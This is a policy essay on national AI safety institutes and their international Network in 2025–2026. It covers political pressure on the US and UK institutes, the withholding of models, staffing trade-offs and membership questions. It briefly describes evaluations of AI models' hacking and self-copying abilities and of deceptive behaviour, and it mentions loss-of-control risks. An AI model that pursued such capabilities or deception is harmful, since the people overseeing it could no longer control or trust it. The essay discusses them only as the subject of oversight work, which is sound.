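
The Network left uplift studies out of its own guidance, so the centre is still doing useful technical work in public.

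The missing results mostly concern American models and political content. NIST has listed no separate evaluation of an American model since the renaming in June 2025, although it uses American models for comparison in its assessments of Chinese ones. The order may therefore have formalised an existing practice.

The loss of results on political content is easier to trace. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, the centre reported that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time when users asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The key findings on GLM-5.2 in July 2026 contained nothing comparable, even though the same administration had ordered the centre to publish research on Chinese censorship.

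Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. Khanna also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre might have to criticise, had called for the centre to get more money and support.

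Both letters relied heavily on the centre's usefulness against China. Budd praised it for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and Khanna warned that Moonshot's newest model might be only three to six months behind the American frontier. The centre seems to have gained more support in Congress by being useful to national policy than by being neutral.

Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the ABC News story, critics said politicians might now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a small office could gain prominence and perhaps money from being close to the president.

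British experience gives the optimists some support, since Burnham published the UK institute's letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI the same day. But nobody outside government can tell whether he would have published a letter that embarrassed him. In Washington the promised benefits haven't arrived, and the centre's budget hasn't grown. The White House could show that the new arrangement had strengthened the centre by letting it publish an unflattering report on an American model.

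### Britain waits for American permission

The UK institute kept its director and its freedom to publish, but in September 2026 it temporarily lost access to new American models. The US government had been tightening its control over the most capable models for months. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a US House of Representatives letter asking Lutnick to explain the decision (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). Five Democratic senators then asked for a clear statement of the policy, arguing that the uncertainty was bad for industry and national security (Washington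 Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026).

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed official justified it by saying that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

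The security reason has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first a chance to repair or exploit them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the delay left them waiting too. Politics may also have played a part. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), recalled Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should stay out of the development of American models. That description hardly fits a national institute that tests models at their developers' invitation.

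The administration reversed itself in October. The Telegraph reported the change on the 11th, and The Straits Times carried Reuters' account the next day in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the first Politico report and the Telegraph's, so the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption began before Politico's story appeared.

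A delay of about seventeen days would probably have pushed the testing of GPT-6.2 Astra until after its release, when a serious finding could no longer prevent the first harm.

Neither government publicly explained the reversal, but Britain doesn't seem to have secured it by staying quiet on policy. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported at the time that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation and tougher security. The institute had lost access despite its technical remit, and regained it even with its government interested in regulation.

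### What survived the pressure

The best evidence for LaRivee's view is that the United States stayed in the Network even though it opposed the UN's scientific panel and did not join the Paris Declaration. US representatives helped the Network agree on its evaluation practices and its first guidance.

The British and American institutes also kept working together. On 23 July, six weeks after the reported order to stop publishing, they released a careful joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 on average. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warned that the network had no active defenders and had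 been built with a way in, and that Kimi K3's overall score was less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark.

A technical remit therefore seems to help governments keep working together when they disagree about policy, which matters a good deal to a network of ten members. It protects a single institute less well against its own government, or against another government that controls the models the institute wants to test.

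Even the joint work has adapted to politics. In 2024, before the American institute was first renamed, the two bodies tested an unreleased American model together. In July 2026 they examined a Chinese model, on a subject where the British and American governments had no reason to disagree. A harder test would be a joint report on an American model with findings that its developer or the US president disliked.

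### Would a broader body have fared better?

A broader body would have given politicians more to object to. The subjects that disappeared from the institutes' stated priorities or published findings were bias in Britain and political content in the United States. Both involve judgements about what an AI system should say to people. Tests of hacking continued in both countries. If the American centre had also published research on jobs, elections and discrimination, an administration that wanted fewer limits on innovators would probably have cut that work first.

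But a wider remit can bring allies. If a body had helped nurses spot errors in medical summaries, or shown a state government that its benefits software was faulty, hospitals and governors might have joined two members of Congress and OpenAI in defending it. This can't be tested well, because no comparable American body had both a broad agenda and the same political overseers.

Most of the damage had little to do with how broad the remit was. Burns would have had the same former employer at a body that studied teenagers' use of chatbots. The White House could have halted reports on employment as easily as reports on hacking, and British researchers studying AI in schools would still have needed the US government's tolerance to see an unreleased American model. Different safeguards would have addressed each problem, though none is complete.

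| What happened | What might have prevented it | Where that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A minister dropped bias from the British institute's priorities | A remit set by Parliament | A new majority can change it |
| The White House removed a director after four days | A fixed term and dismissal only for stated reasons | A president may dismiss the director anyway |
| Officials paused reports | A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for secrets | Officials can classify too much |
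| Developers withheld models from Britain | A British law requiring access before a UK launch | A conflicting American order |

A legal basis would have made some of these decisions slower and more public. Lutnick could re-establish the American institute under a new name without asking Congress, but he would have needed its consent if the institute's name and duties had been written into law. However, a statute does not always protect a technical body from politics. Few public bodies do more technical work than the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the law gives its commissioner a four-year term, but Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak jobs figures.

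Funding only partly protects these bodies. The UK institute is far better funded than the American centre, but it was the one that lost access to models. Its budget paid for staff and computing power, which couldn't replace that access. The American centre's small budget does make it easier to sideline, because an agency with a dozen staff has trouble continuing its work after losing two directors.

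Control over publication matters more than a narrow remit. The UN's scientific panel has a much wider remit than any institute and faced open American opposition, but it kept publishing because it doesn't need governments' approval. The trade-off is that it is further from power. It also doesn't test unreleased models, so the US government had less to withhold from it. An institute could have some of the same protection if its government agreed that reports would come out by default after, say, 60 days unless a minister publicly gave a reason for holding one back. The minister could still keep the questions in a test of weapons knowledge secret, but not the existence of a report.

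Joint testing provides another safeguard, one that doesn't depend on any single government granting it. When two institutes hold the same results, neither can suppress them alone. This works best for models that anyone can download. To test a closed American model, the British institute still needs the US government to let the developer share it.

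## What a wider agenda and membership would cost

Joint reports are harder for any one government to suppress, but they take staff time, and most institutes have few people to spare. A wider agenda would give the same staff more work, and each new member would mean more colleagues to consult.

### New jobs for the British institute

Britain's institute has far more money than most, but it still has to choose what to work on. After it lost access to new American models in September 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that it could no longer count on early access and should develop other work.

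Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the private firms that check AI systems for customers. It would start by helping to make Inspect, which is free software, the industry's standard tool. It would also help the government decide what a firm must be able to do before it tests AI for uses such as the electricity grid. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that qualify. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted 524 companies in this market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a similar figure but date it to 2030, five years too early.

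They also propose research on verification, or ways to check a claim about an AI system or its developer without taking anyone's word for it. For example, a government might want to confirm that a rival had paused a training run. Another option is research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute's partner would be ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that less pre-release testing would free up capacity for this, though they still worry about overstretching the technical staff. Cutting back may free fewer people than they hope. The AI Security Institute reported that evaluations designed to bring out a model's full abilities are getting longer and more expensive, while faster releases leave less time to run them. Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Capping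 the token budget is a risky way to save because it can make models, especially newer ones, look less capable than they are.

The two proposals would also need different staff. People without a background in frontier research could write much of the guidance for government buyers, whereas verification would need the scientists who now design tests. Helping the industry therefore seems likely to divert fewer scientists from testing, but a bigger assurance industry would also give staff recruited from American AI developers more reasons to leave early. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton credits the institute with bringing such people into government for a "tour of duty", after which they can help British start-ups.

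Canada's institute gets some of its research done without hiring. It funds outside experts through CIFAR, a research organisation, and itself runs projects such as joint testing, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* also describes a $1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research. Someone still has to choose the projects and judge the results, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't want the British institute to do that job.

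Public bodies that hire safety researchers may take them away from the companies building the models, where they might do more good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for a proposed international research project and suggests that researchers could hold posts in both places. That might work for research on safeguards, but it would be a bad arrangement for evaluators, who shouldn't be judging their other employer's model.

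### Ten people and four jobs

Imagine an institute with ten technical staff in a country that uses a lot of AI but builds none of the leading models. All the figures in this example are invented. In one year:

- **Frontier testing** takes six people. They find 20 serious problems if developers share unreleased models, but only 4 if they don't.
- **Local-language testing** takes at least four people, who find 12 problems in the chatbots that public services use. Six people would find 16.
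- **Standards work** takes two people. It lets the institute reuse tests from abroad, which reveal 8 more problems.
- **Policy advice** takes two people. They find no problems themselves, but ministries and companies fix 75% of the problems the institute reports instead of 50%.

Doing all four would take 14 people. The table shows how many problems get fixed under three plans that ten people could carry out. The last plan assigns six people to local-language testing.

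| Assumption | Frontier and local-language testing | Frontier testing, standards, advice | Local-language testing, standards, advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with early access | 16 | **21** | 18 |
| Developers refuse early access | 8 | 9 | **18** |
| A foreign institute would have passed on 12 of the 20 frontier problems anyway | 10 | 12 | **18** |
| Frontier testing needs eight people | Not possible | 15, without standards | **18** |
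| Ministries fix 75% without any advice | **24** | 21 | 18 |
| Each frontier problem counts as three | 36 | **51** | 18 |

With early access, combining frontier testing with standards and advice gets more problems fixed than doing both kinds of testing. Staff find 28 problems with the first approach, and 75% of them, or 21, get fixed. They find 32 with the second, but without advisers only half, or 16, get fixed.

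If the institute keeps its standards and advice teams, frontier testing has to find more than 16 new problems to be a better choice than local-language testing. An institute won't find that many if developers ignore it or if it gets most of the same findings from a larger institute abroad.

The weight given to each problem matters even more. If one flaw that helps someone make a pathogen counts as much as three chatbots giving wrong advice about benefits, frontier testing scores far higher with early access. Without early access, the institute finds only 4 such flaws, which count as 12, and local-language testing still scores higher. Britain's institute usually gets early access, so it has good reason to keep frontier testing first. For an institute without it, local work is often a better use of the next hire.

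### Dividing the work between countries

A small institute can leave frontier testing to others only if they do it and share what they find. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns if every new institute ran the same general evaluations. They suggested that institutes could specialise by national strength:

- Japan and the Netherlands, which make important equipment or materials for the chip industry, could work on how governments oversee the computing power behind AI.
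- Britain and Canada, which have many AI experts, could concentrate on research.
- The EU and Brazil, which are more willing to regulate, could set limits for industry.

Smaller countries could share a regional institute, much as EU countries share the AI Office. Some specialists already work outside government. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points to METR, a Californian research institute that tests whether models can copy themselves without help, and Apollo Research, a London company that studies deceptive behaviour.

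Araujo and colleagues had doubts about their own idea. They asked how information about a model would pass between an institute that only does research and one that belongs to a regulator, and how countries that had taken competitive measures against each other would cooperate smoothly. Relying on another country for testing is also a risk. If a country had left all its frontier testing to Britain, the interruption in September would have affected that country too.

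Some duplication is also useful. Singapore's low maths score in the first joint exercise was noticed because two other institutes had run the same test. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warned that avoiding all duplication could produce a research "monoculture", in which nobody checks a shared method. Araujo and colleagues also supported overlap as an extra safeguard.

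The members could avoid most of the duplicated work and keep some of the checks it provides. If ten institutes needed ten tests, each could design one and repeat one that another member designed. Each institute would then do two jobs instead of ten, and each test would be run by two institutes.

### What thirty members would do to the diary

Ten members make 45 pairs, since each can pair with nine others and 10 × 9 counts every pair twice. Thirty members make 435, so tripling the membership would create almost ten times as many pairs.

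If every pair of institutes held a monthly one-hour call, each institute would spend 9 hours a month on calls in a Network of ten members and 29 hours in a Network of thirty. At the ten-person institute, 29 hours is nearly a fifth of one person's working time.

A coordinator makes this much more manageable. Britain took on that role in December 2025, according to the UK government. If the other 29 members dealt only with the coordinator, a network of thirty would have 29 links instead of 435, though the coordinator would have to maintain all of them. The members would still need to agree on the final text of any guidance, which took ten members 20 months.

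Adan and colleagues feared that a growing group might settle for whatever its least interested member would accept. They proposed working groups, some permanent and some for a single project, which members would join based on the subjects they know or care about. Five groups of six would contain 75 pairs of members. Shared seats also keep the number of pairs down. If the EU's 26 countries other than France joined separately in place of the EU, the Network would have 35 members and 595 pairs.

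### Core members, associates and observers

Adan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also proposed three levels of membership:

| Level | Who could join | What they could do | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use everything the Network shares | Take part in all activities and help to run the Network |
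| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some shared resources, follow decisions without voting | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Join particular projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice |

Companies could, for example, help write test methods without joining a group that sets the Network's priorities. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because developers would probably want to keep choosing which institutes they deal with.

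Membership levels would keep decisions manageable, but they could also take votes away from countries that already have little influence. Kenya joined without an institute, so under these criteria it would probably become an associate. India isn't in the Network but has an institute, so it might qualify as a core member. The Network could avoid demoting Kenya by letting existing members keep their status, or by paying for the staff Kenya would need. Adan and colleagues suggested joint funding to help members with fewer resources take part, possibly with each member contributing according to the size of its economy.

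They also proposed a small secretariat in which Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent places and one to three other members would take turns. A permanent American place looks less attractive now that the US centre has lost two directors in a year.

### What members can tell each other

Adding members also adds people who could leak a secret. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a given document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten members and 26% with thirty.

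Thurnherr considered what the British and American institutes, which have the closest contact with frontier developers, should tell the rest of the Network. If information would be useful to share, the institutes should first ask whether it might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, they should share it. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. They should decide less clear cases individually.

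| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | How to set up an institute, standards for tests and risk management, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, results after a model's release |
| Keep back | Results before release, access to unreleased models, the models' parameters, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

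Sharing detailed test methods would help other institutes a great deal but could also help attackers. Test results shared before a model's release could reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and a company that no longer trusts an institute may stop sharing models with it.

This limits what the Network can do about incidents. Its members could agree on what counts as an incident without exposing secrets, which would make it easier to build a reporting system later. But the most detailed reports, which might reveal how to steal a model, would stay with a few governments.

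Thurnherr expected these categories to need frequent revision, partly because the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage. A larger Network would probably have to move some items down the table, so admitting more countries could reduce what each of them gains by joining.

### Whether to admit China

China isn't among the ten members that AISI listed in July 2026. Adan and colleagues saw good reasons to involve it. It develops models close to the frontier, it has been willing to discuss AI safety abroad, and dangers such as autonomous cyber attacks cross borders. Leaving it out also makes incompatible safety standards more likely. However, the United States and its allies worry about how China might misuse AI, and some members may refuse to work closely with a rival.

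Associate membership would let China join working groups without a vote. Other members could still meet without China, as governments did at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended only some sessions. Alternatively, Chinese institutions could join as observers. Besides the Shanghai AI Lab, Adan and colleagues mention a Tsinghua University institute that studies international AI governance, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which evaluates AI models on its own platform. Because CAICT is part of a ministry, members would learn more from it about the government's views, but some would also be more reluctant to invite it.

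An observer helping to define an incident would learn few secrets, since anyone can already download Inspect and read the Network's guidance. The political risk is greater, because one of the US centre's priorities is tracking the country's competition with China. If admitting CAICT led the United States to leave, the Network would lose the home country of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the members want from China. They can agree on how to score a test without China's involvement. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. If the two countries agreed on such guardrails, each would want to check that the other was complying, so their testers would have to accept some of the same methods. A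 small joint project now would show whether the testers can do that.

Waiting has become riskier since China started its own body. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN system. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and President Xi Jinping offered 5,000 AI training places over five years. A month later the organisation had 38 members. Stanciuc reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they couldn't belong to both camps.

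That would make it harder for the Network to recruit in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government choosing between training places and a seat without a vote may well prefer the training. The Network would need to offer newcomers something they can use, such as help with testing a health chatbot in their own language, though it doesn't have to match China's membership.

### Starting narrow and widening later

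A small club can act sooner, which matters when risks are urgent. Ho and colleagues, who wrote before any AI safety institute existed, thought countries at the frontier, or like-minded countries with the right expertise, might have to deal with such risks first. They also thought a body could take on new roles over time. A joint safety research project, for example, might gradually start building scientific consensus as well. But they warned that a club of like-minded countries could find it harder to bring others in later.

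Adan and colleagues were optimistic about growth, pointing out that some international organisations began with a small secretariat and expanded it. The precedents in Ho and colleagues suggest that outsiders need a reason to follow a club's rules. Many countries that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force still follow its standards against money laundering because they think it is in their interest. In aviation, states keep out flights from places without International Civil Aviation Organization certification. The Network can't close markets to countries that ignore its guidance, so it has to attract them by making that guidance useful.

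The Network's agenda has widened without a new mandate. Its joint tests began with school maths and reading in 2024 and had moved on to AI agents by July 2025. The Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports that participants at the December 2025 meeting stressed fitting a test to the system's subject, use and audience. Supporters of testing in context want much the same. But the joint work is still limited to what testers can measure, and does not cover liability or how countries should share the benefits of AI.

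The US government called the ten members "initial" in 2024, and the same ten remain. Starting narrow seems to have done little harm to the agenda so far, but there is no sign yet that it makes new members easier to recruit.

Methods can also become harder to change as more countries use them. Thurnherr warned that mistakes may be harder to correct once an institute has shared a strategy or research agenda with others. Suppose the Network compares 30 models under one scoring rule, and a new member then shows that the rule misjudges polite refusals in Hindi. The members would have to score all 30 again or give up comparing old results with new ones.

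Araujo and colleagues wanted an institute's list of priorities to show which areas it would take up next. The Network could do the same for membership by saying what a country must do to join and when it will next consider applications. It could also invite outsiders into projects before it chooses a method. An Indian team that joined the coming work on agents could point out the problem with Hindi while it was still easy to fix.
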